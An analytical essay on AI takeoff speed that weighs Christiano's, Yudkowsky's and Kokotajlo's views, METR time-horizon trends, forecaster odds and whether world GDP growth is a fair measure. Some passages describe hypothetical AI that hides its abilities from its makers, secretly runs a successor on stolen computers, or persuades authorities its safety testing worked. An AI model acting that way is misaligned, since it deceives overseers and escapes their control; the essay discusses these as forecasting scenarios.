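AI companies already say that AI speeds up their research. Tadepalli describes the most detailed measurement, which comes from Anthropic. The company sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by staff time and rated how far AI had automated it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its Claude models "lead" 26 percent of this work under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and has not published the list of tasks.

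Even if the 26 percent figure is accurate, it is not enough for a large acceleration. Under Tadepalli's baseline assumptions about how well research tasks substitute for one another, unlimited AI labour on 26 percent of tasks would speed up research by a factor of at most 2.2. At 90 percent of tasks, the limit would be about 370. So the rise from 1 to 26 percent in six months matters more for what it suggests about the next few years than for its effect so far.

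In August 2025, before that rise, METR (2025), a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, published a small survey of 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. METR asked them how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029, meaning that some two-year period would contain as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20 percent among the experts and 8 percent among the superforecasters. When they were asked to assume that AI could beat human researchers at month-long projects, the medians rose to 20.5 and 18 percent.

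The groups disagreed much more about what faster AI progress would do to the world. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a doubling of world energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18 percent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. A gap remained even assuming a threefold acceleration in AI, because the superforecasters expected physical barriers and human decisions to get in the way. With so few participants, the exact numbers are unreliable, but the pattern suggests people can agree about AI research and still disagree sharply about economic growth.

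Christiano expects AI that doubles the speed of AI research as a whole to come well before anything more dramatic. In one illustration, he says the speed might double again after another six months, then after three more, and so on. Even if the doublings continued indefinitely, these intervals would add up to only a year. Research progress could therefore be smooth and still be too fast to track with annual growth figures, so Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff also depends on AI products raising output before this point. However, he thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people can't or won't use AI to speed up AI research and then suddenly start.

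### A missing ingredient

Yudkowsky's best evidence that a small improvement can have an enormous effect is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Evolution adds only a few genes at a time, so a human brain must be a fairly modest modification of an ape's. It evolved for tasks such as chipping stone tools and outwitting other people, but humans later used much the same brain to build nuclear power plants. Yudkowsky infers that some small changes to a mind's design open up a huge range of abilities at once. If AI researchers found such a change, they could also run the new system on a hundred times as many chips, whereas nobody can scale up a brain that way.

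Christiano again replies that AI companies are optimising for technological power, whereas evolution was not. If general intelligence makes AI more useful, he expects companies to accept slower, more expensive systems to get it as early as possible, so he expects the first general systems to be weak. He adds that features nobody is optimising often change abruptly in human technology too.

Yudkowsky thinks this explains why AI might differ from apes but doesn't establish that AI progress will be smooth. He also doubts that the first general AI would be weak in the way early humans were. It might already write software, do precise arithmetic and know most of what people have published.

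The rise of humans looks less sudden when measured in ordinary years. People with modern brains lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed, and world output took centuries to double for most of the time since. Yudkowsky answers that 10,000 years is a very short time for evolution, and that the equivalent for AI might be a month between a system that is mediocre at improving itself and one that is great at it. But we can't use this example to convert evolutionary time into laboratory time. It shows that a small change in design can eventually have enormous effects, but not that they will come within a year.

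AI progress since their 2021 exchange gives Christiano some support. METR measures a system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. According to Tadepalli, the time horizon of the best systems has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. That is very fast, but the trend has been fairly regular, unlike a leap from ape to human. Customers have also paid for systems at many levels of ability along the way.

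A different kind of AI could still break the trend. Christiano thinks a new method is usually worse than the old one at first, and that in a field as large as AI, people start investing in the new method well before it catches up. He gives solar power, digital computers and deep learning as examples. If he is right, observers would see the new method closing the gap before it overtook the old one. He notes that they could miss this if a large private project stayed secret until it was far ahead.

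### Capable AI that stays out of use

Output could also jump when something stops holding it back. Yudkowsky expects bureaucracy to hold it back. He pointed out in 2021 that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, so AI that designed one in an hour would save almost no time. As an example of the remaining delay, MacAskill notes that American regulators held a key meeting on authorising the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its final trial results. Governments could also make their countries richer by letting people build more houses, but often they don't, and Yudkowsky expects them to be no more willing to let AI build the houses.

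But a sudden takeoff also requires the barriers to come down quickly. Suppose AI could double world output, but rules and caution kept it from adding anything. If people adopted it evenly over seven years once those barriers fell, it would add about 10 percent a year. Over three years, it would add about 26 percent a year. Growth from AI alone would exceed 30 percent a year only if the whole world adopted it in less than about 2.6 years.

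Laws rarely change that fast everywhere. Each country has its own rules, and usually separate regulators for medicine, transport and finance, so world output would probably rise in stages. Christiano also expects adoption delays to shrink gradually as AI improves. Firms take a long time to adopt today's systems, and a very powerful system could almost install itself, but he expects systems in between to take an intermediate amount of time.

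A laboratory that withholds its best model is a bigger problem for the gradual view, because one company can end the delay in a day by releasing the model. Withholding it would keep economic output low only if competitors also held back or were far behind. Otherwise, customers would buy the competitors' slightly weaker models, and growth would start to rise.

An AI system might also hold itself back. Yudkowsky imagines a system with goals its makers never intended. If it could hide only 95 percent of what it was doing, it would do nothing suspicious, because its makers would notice the rest, but it would act once it could hide everything. Its behaviour would then change abruptly without any change in the law, even if its abilities had improved smoothly.

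### Jobs that AI can't half do

Tadepalli mentions a model of Ord's in which an AI system has the same chance of failing in each hour's worth of human work. A system with a one-hour time horizon finishes half of all one-hour tasks but only 0.4 percent of eight-hour tasks, because it has to get through eight hours in a row without failing. A system with an eight-hour horizon finishes half of the eight-hour tasks. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, it grows from one hour to eight in about 13 months. Over that time, AI would go from nearly useless to quite useful for a firm that had only eight-hour tasks and got almost nothing from nearly finished ones.

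A fast-growing horizon would weaken the usual reply that AI won't become useful everywhere at once because other tasks take five minutes or five months. Using the software and research tasks in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60 percent of the work that still needed people. At the recent pace, AI would take over about 92 percent of the remaining work every year. If the whole economy were like this, growth would almost certainly skip the range from 10 to 30 percent.

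Time horizons have been growing at about this rate since 2023, but world output is still growing by about 3 percent a year. A system that fails half the time is not good enough for most paid work, and many jobs involve physical labour or dealing with other people. The calculation may still be reasonable for AI research, where tasks are more like METR's.

Christiano doubts that removing the last person from a process will matter much, because he thinks people will by then be improving the results only slightly. Yudkowsky objects that horses did not disappear from transport in this way, and neither did humans from the top level of Go. The effect probably depends on how well AI can already do the last task. Replacing people changes little if AI is almost as good as they are, but output could rise steeply if AI couldn't do the task at all and people were a bottleneck. For growth in the whole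 economy to jump, this would have to happen in a large part of it at about the same time.

### Yudkowsky's scenario

Yudkowsky combines several of these ideas into a future where growth stays near 5 percent a year until AI kills everyone. In one version he sketched in 2021, a laboratory uses an AI system in a dozen internal experiments, some of which help to build smaller AI systems. It then asks the next version to improve itself and, pleased with the results, gives it ten times as much computing power. The improved system realises it should hide its abilities from people. It secretly designs a successor and runs it on stolen computers elsewhere on the internet, where it becomes superintelligent. No customer ever uses the later versions, so they add nothing to measured output.

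He offers this only as an illustration and says his view doesn't depend on the details. He thinks world output tends to return to its usual path after a disturbance, and that only something as powerful as a superintelligence could move it off that path for good.

Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger argued against a four-year doubling by listing the things that would all have to happen for one to occur. Researchers must be able to build AI that is capable enough to double world output but doesn't lead to superintelligence within four years. Someone has to choose to build it, firms have to use it for many purposes, and regulators have to let them. Yudkowsky agreed. The concrete example he imagined was a group that uses language models to persuade voters to allow open borders and more housing.

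Any future looks unlikely when someone lists everything it requires, and Yudkowsky's own scenario requires many things too. Some items on Bensinger's list also make others more likely, because AI that is useful to many firms attracts investment and gives governments a reason to allow it. Some of the list has already come true, since companies have built general AI systems and sold them widely since 2021. The hardest item is a gap of several years between AI that can transform the economy and superintelligence, and nobody knows whether there will be one.

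### Kokotajlo's scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the people behind *AI 2027*, expects a sudden takeoff because he thinks superintelligence may be only a few years away and that world output will double in a year or less once it exists. Earlier AI could double output first only if firms spread it through the economy in the short time that remains. Unlike Yudkowsky, he doesn't need to assume that earlier AI is useless or illegal, since even valuable AI might not spread in time. After OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, he said recent progress was making this outcome look more likely.

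Christiano partly agrees about the effect of timing. In 2021 Yudkowsky asked him whether his prediction would change if everything went crazy in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano answered that a full takeoff by 2025 would violate important assumptions behind his view, because he expected companies to have invested trillions of dollars by the time AI could transform the world. Investment has grown enormously since then, so a fairly early takeoff is now easier to reconcile with his argument.

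Kokotajlo's argument is much stronger against the doubling test than against the 10-before-30 test. If superintelligence arrived in 2030, world output would have to grow by an average of 19 percent a year from 2026 through 2029 to complete a doubling first. The 10-before-30 test would need only one year of growth between 10 and 30 percent, which could come as late as 2029. Short timelines make even that difficult, because being close to superintelligence doesn't shorten the wait for new power stations, factories and regulatory approval.

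### What odds do forecasters give?

Metaculus has questions on both of Christiano's doubling tests. *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (Metaculus, 2022) covers the 8-year and 2-year version. WilliamKiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, asks whether any four-year doubling will happen before 2050. *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (Metaculus, 2020) covers growth of at least 30 percent.

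| Who and when | Question | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, late 2021 | Will world output double in one year with no complete four-year doubling before it? | about 30% |
| Kokotajlo, late 2021 | Will takeoff be fast, judged by how quickly world output doubles? | about 85% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 (222 forecasters) | Will a four-year doubling finish before the first one-year doubling? | 57% |
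| Metaculus, October 2025 (45 forecasters) | Will an eight-year doubling finish before a two-year doubling? | 61% |
| WilliamKiely's question, October 2025 (92 forecasters) | Will world output double within four years before 2050? | 43% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 (174 forecasters) | If human-level AI is developed, will world output grow by at least 30% in any of the next 15 years? | 58% |

Christiano and Kokotajlo gave the odds of a sudden takeoff, while the 57 and 61 percent from Metaculus are the odds of a gradual one. Kokotajlo gave 70 percent when he used a more intuitive definition of a fast takeoff. According to Bensinger, Yudkowsky would put the chance that the world economy doubles in four years before it doubles in one year at far less than 30 percent.

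Christiano's 30 percent leaves less than 70 percent for a gradual takeoff, because he also put perhaps 10 to 20 percent on each of several other unusual futures, including one where growth never explodes and one where a single power stops growth before a four-year doubling. He said he had intended the doubling test to describe something more abrupt than anything in history. When someone told him about AI Impacts' two apparent exceptions around the start of agriculture, he admitted he had been wrong, though he doubted the ancient figures.

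The two Metaculus forecasts are hard to reconcile. Forecasters put the odds of a "yes" to the question about order at 57 percent. But a "yes" by the 2050 deadline would require a four-year doubling before then, which forecasters considered only 43 percent likely, so the first figure should be no higher than 43 percent. Different people answered the two questions, and some may have answered the one about order as if an explosion were certain to happen eventually. In that case, 57 percent is closer to the odds that a takeoff would be gradual if one happened.

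The odds on the four-year doubling test were also 57 percent in April 2025, so they hardly moved that year, and they predate the 2026 surge in AI revenue. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* expected a gap of about 3.35 years between AGI and the first year in which world output is 25 percent above its previous peak, though the figure doesn't show which comes first.

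None of these forecasts directly addresses the 10-before-30 test. The question about eight-year and two-year doublings is the closest, but it depends on total growth over multiple years, while a single year of growth can decide the 10-before-30 test. Kokotajlo could therefore, without contradiction, give an 85 percent chance of a sudden takeoff by the doubling test and a much lower chance that growth will skip the range from 10 to 30 percent.

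## Is economic output the right thing to measure?

Kokotajlo has given odds on how quickly world output will double, but he thinks people pay too much attention to output. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He expects this point to be a period rather than a single day, and thinks there is a good chance it will come years before economic growth rises.

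He starts from the fact that faster growth and loss of control would both result from more capable AI. They might require different abilities, and each would follow after its own delay. Unless the abilities and the delays happen to match, the two events will come at different times.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why people might lose control first. New AI abilities tend to start out very expensive. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run can't replace office workers, but a political faction could afford one as its chief strategist. Raising world growth also means designing products, building factories and competing with established firms, which could take longer than a coup or a war. An AI with harmful goals might even succeed without a coup, just by persuading the authorities that its safety testing had worked and that its critics were paranoid. Rival superpowers could also keep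 their best AI secret, so it never added to output.

One objection is that there are many more ways for AI to be useful than to take control, so some extra growth should come first. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth might require automating something like 30 percent of human tasks, and AI that could do that might also be able to take control. But 10 percent growth, the lower threshold in the 10-before-30 test, seems to require less automation than that. If displaced workers move to other tasks, automating about 9 percent of tasks in one year is enough.

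He also describes two futures in which growth gives the wrong impression. In one, AI products are profitable and people are already alarmed, but robots and self-driving cars take years to spread. By then, research has advanced so far that growth jumps from 3 percent a year to 300 percent. This fails the 10-before-30 test despite years of warning. In the other, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI quickly neutralises its opponents but is too expensive to transform the economy, so output doubles over a four-year period before it doubles within a single year. This would probably pass the test, even though people lost control with little warning.

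Kokotajlo would therefore call a takeoff slow if, before the point of no return, smaller AI failures had worried people, many different AI systems and projects existed, and the world had become strange.

### Conquest before growth

Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. He concludes that much of the world had passed its point of no return before growth accelerated.

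Christiano replied that growth was already extraordinary by 1700, especially in individual countries. He measured growth by population, which for most of history grew roughly in line with output.

| Period | Britain | Spain | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% a year | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% |

Even 0.14 percent a year was fast by earlier standards. At that rate, the world's population would have grown about 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1000, while the usual estimates imply about 50-fold. Christiano compared the centuries before 1700 to a future in which American output doubles in 15 years and then in seven, and cautious observers admit only at the end that something has changed. Kokotajlo agreed that the example supported him less than he had thought, but he still considered such a gap between control and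 growth plausible.

The Spanish figures support Kokotajlo's argument better than the British ones do. Spain had conquered the Aztec and Inca empires by about 1540, and its population growth barely rose over the next 160 years, so faster growth at home doesn't seem to have been necessary for conquest. Britain's growth rose much more, but Britain acquired most of its empire later.

### When half of the economy gets cheaper

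Output can also understate progress in technology already in wide use. Suppose people spend half their money on things AI can make and half on things it can't, and always want the two in equal amounts. A basket of both costs $100. If AI makes its half 10 times cheaper, the basket costs $55, and the same money buys 82 percent more baskets. If AI makes its half 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50, and the same money buys 100 percent more. The further thousandfold fall in price adds only about 10 percent to output, because by then nearly all the money goes to the other half.

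This hides the later part of a takeoff more than its start. If the price falls 10,000-fold at a steady rate over ten years, output grows by 43 percent in the first year, 21 percent in the second and only 1.5 percent in the fifth, even though AI's half still gets 2.5 times cheaper every year. That path fails the 10-before-30 test, which is the right result for a sudden change. If the price falls only tenfold over the ten years, growth starts at 11 percent and then declines, so it never reaches 30 percent.

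Measured growth can also depend on which year's prices statisticians use. *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* imagines an economy that spends equal amounts on apples and brass. The price of brass then falls to a tenth of its old level, and people use five times as much brass. Output triples at the old prices but rises only 36 percent at the new ones. The post concludes that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least, so smooth past growth is almost no evidence about whether an AI takeoff would be smooth.

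Commenters on the post reply that most rich countries now update the prices every year and link the results, instead of using one fixed year's prices. The American method averages growth at old and new prices, which gives about 102 percent in this example. If brass had been only 5 percent of spending, the same breakthrough would have raised output by 20 percent at the old prices, 2 percent at the new ones and 11 percent by the American method. The choice of method could therefore determine whether growth reached 10 percent in a given year.

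*GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) describes a problem that better data can't fix. Real growth is the average growth rate of each product's quantity, weighted by spending. If food is the only product and its output grows by 5 percent a year, the economy grows by 5 percent. If someone then invents string quartets, and the number of performances grows by 1 percent a year, people are better off, but measured growth falls towards 1 percent as they spend a larger share of their money on music. AI that invented many new products could similarly make people far richer without raising measured growth much.

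Trammell gives roughly even odds that growth will peak at no more than about ten times its current rate, close to the 30 percent threshold. In some of those futures, robots multiply extremely fast. So someone who forecasts that growth will never reach 30 percent may still expect AI to be important.

### Free services, better models and late figures

GDP includes little or nothing when someone uses a free chatbot, however useful the answer is. Measured growth also depends on how well statisticians adjust for quality. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that American spending on AI computing grew by 142 percent in 2025, and that AI production grew by more than 2,200 percent after adjusting for better chips and more efficient software.

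If all of that improvement had passed into final products, it would have added about 4 percentage points to American growth, or roughly one point to world growth. Korinek and McKelvey call this an upper bound and don't claim that errors in measuring AI matter much for total output today. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) adds that a twentyfold rise in quality isn't a twentyfold rise in value, because users may care little about extra speed or power beyond some point. So the world economy can't already be growing 10 percent a year with the growth missed through poor measurement.

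This measurement error could matter more later. AI companies now compete mainly with last year's AI, so their prices fall almost as fast as their products improve. Once AI competes directly with human workers, prices might stop falling so fast. Korinek and McKelvey warn that growth might then appear in the statistics "potentially abruptly". Official figures could then show a jump in growth partly because earlier figures had understated it.

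New products can take years to enter official price indices. Korinek and McKelvey cite research finding that American statisticians overstated inflation in telephone services by about 2.3 percentage points a year because they were slow to include mobile phones. Agencies also revise growth figures as better data arrive, and they sometimes change what counts as output, as when they started counting research spending as investment after decades of not doing so. A first estimate of 9.7 percent growth could easily become 10.2 percent, so anyone betting on the 10-before-30 test should agree in advance which version of the figures counts.

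Measuring only the leading country's output would give earlier warning, as Britain's growth did before 1700, but national figures are easier to distort. Ireland reported growth of about 26 percent for 2015, largely because multinational companies had moved patents and other assets there. AI companies could do the same with their models. World output is less vulnerable because moving an asset between countries doesn't create a new one.

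### What else could we measure?

The alternatives would mostly move earlier than world growth, but they reveal different things.

| Measure | What a rise would show | When it would probably move |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research done by AI | AI may be speeding up its own development | First |
| Length of tasks AI can complete | AI can work alone for longer | Before firms adopt the systems |
| Share of cognitive tasks AI could do | AI is closer to replacing people | Before firms adopt the systems |
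| AI companies' revenue or share prices | Customers or investors find AI valuable | As adoption begins |
| World output | AI has changed much of the economy | Last |

AI revenue is still informative in 2026 because it is growing several-fold a year. Kokotajlo considers the market value of leading AI companies a much better measure than world output. Share prices can rise before sales do because investors try to anticipate profits, but they can also rise because investors are too optimistic. Neither revenue nor share prices would reveal a powerful system that a government kept secret.

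**The time AI takes to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to 100 percent**, Davidson's measure, is closest to what people usually mean by takeoff speed. It would show progress even if regulation kept AI out of housing and medicine, a possibility that *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* raises. A reply to that post raises the question of which measure would have shown computers replacing typists. Typist employment would have shown it, but only after firms had adopted computers. Davidson's measure would move earlier, but nobody can observe it directly.

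**The length of tasks AI can complete** has been the most popular measure, but the original test can no longer reliably measure the best systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say these abilities are also getting harder to measure. When METR asked AI models to design new tests, its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

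METR's estimate of how fast AI's time horizon grows is more reliable than its estimate of the horizon's exact length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied how METR estimates the time people need for each task. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, but the horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore still useful for judging whether progress is speeding up. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so steady doubling in task length doesn't mean steady progress in ability.

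Results on test tasks are also a poor guide to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data to estimate the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time. His estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, while extrapolations from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap arises because the companies' own experts work faster than the outsiders whose times METR used for its tasks.

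**The share of AI research that AI does** would give the earliest warning of the feedback loop that could cause a sudden takeoff. By Anthropic's own ratings, this share has changed a great deal in 2026. A related measure is the speedup in research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). As of October 2026, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

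World growth stayed at its usual rate over the same period, so it did not reflect this change. But outsiders can't easily check METR's conclusion. Naam says Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence, and he cites two economists who think higher spending explains much of the acceleration. A laboratory also has reasons to exaggerate its progress to investors and to play it down to regulators.

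### The case for keeping the growth test

World output is much harder to manipulate. The figure combines data from many countries' statistical agencies, and raising measured world growth from 9 to 10 percent would mean inventing about $1.2 trillion of output. Anyone can look up the result. It also counts only what people produce, so a system that does well on tests but nobody uses can't raise it.

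Several of the measurement problems are also less serious for a test that compares one year with the next. Real GDP is a poor measure of how much better life is than in 1960, but a commenter on *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* explains that it works reasonably well over short periods, when prices and habits haven't changed much. It would work less well over a year in which AI made half of the economy ten times cheaper. Even Trammell, who doubts that GDP measures prosperity, grants that its growth might be a fair guide to how fast the world seems to be changing.

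Kokotajlo would rather have a vague definition of takeoff that captures what matters than a precise one that doesn't. He seems to be right when the purpose is deciding when to act, since a government that waited for 10 percent growth might wait too long. But vague definitions make it hard to find out who was wrong. In 2026, AI agents carried out several hacking attacks and the head of Anthropic called for a slowdown. People could disagree about whether these events were the warning that Kokotajlo associates with a slow takeoff or were too minor to count.

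The 10-before-30 test leaves less room for that argument because it requires people who say takeoff will be "gradual" or "sudden" to make a prediction that could turn out false. The test doesn't show when people will lose control of AI, so anyone who expects that to happen before growth reaches 10 percent should give separate odds on it.
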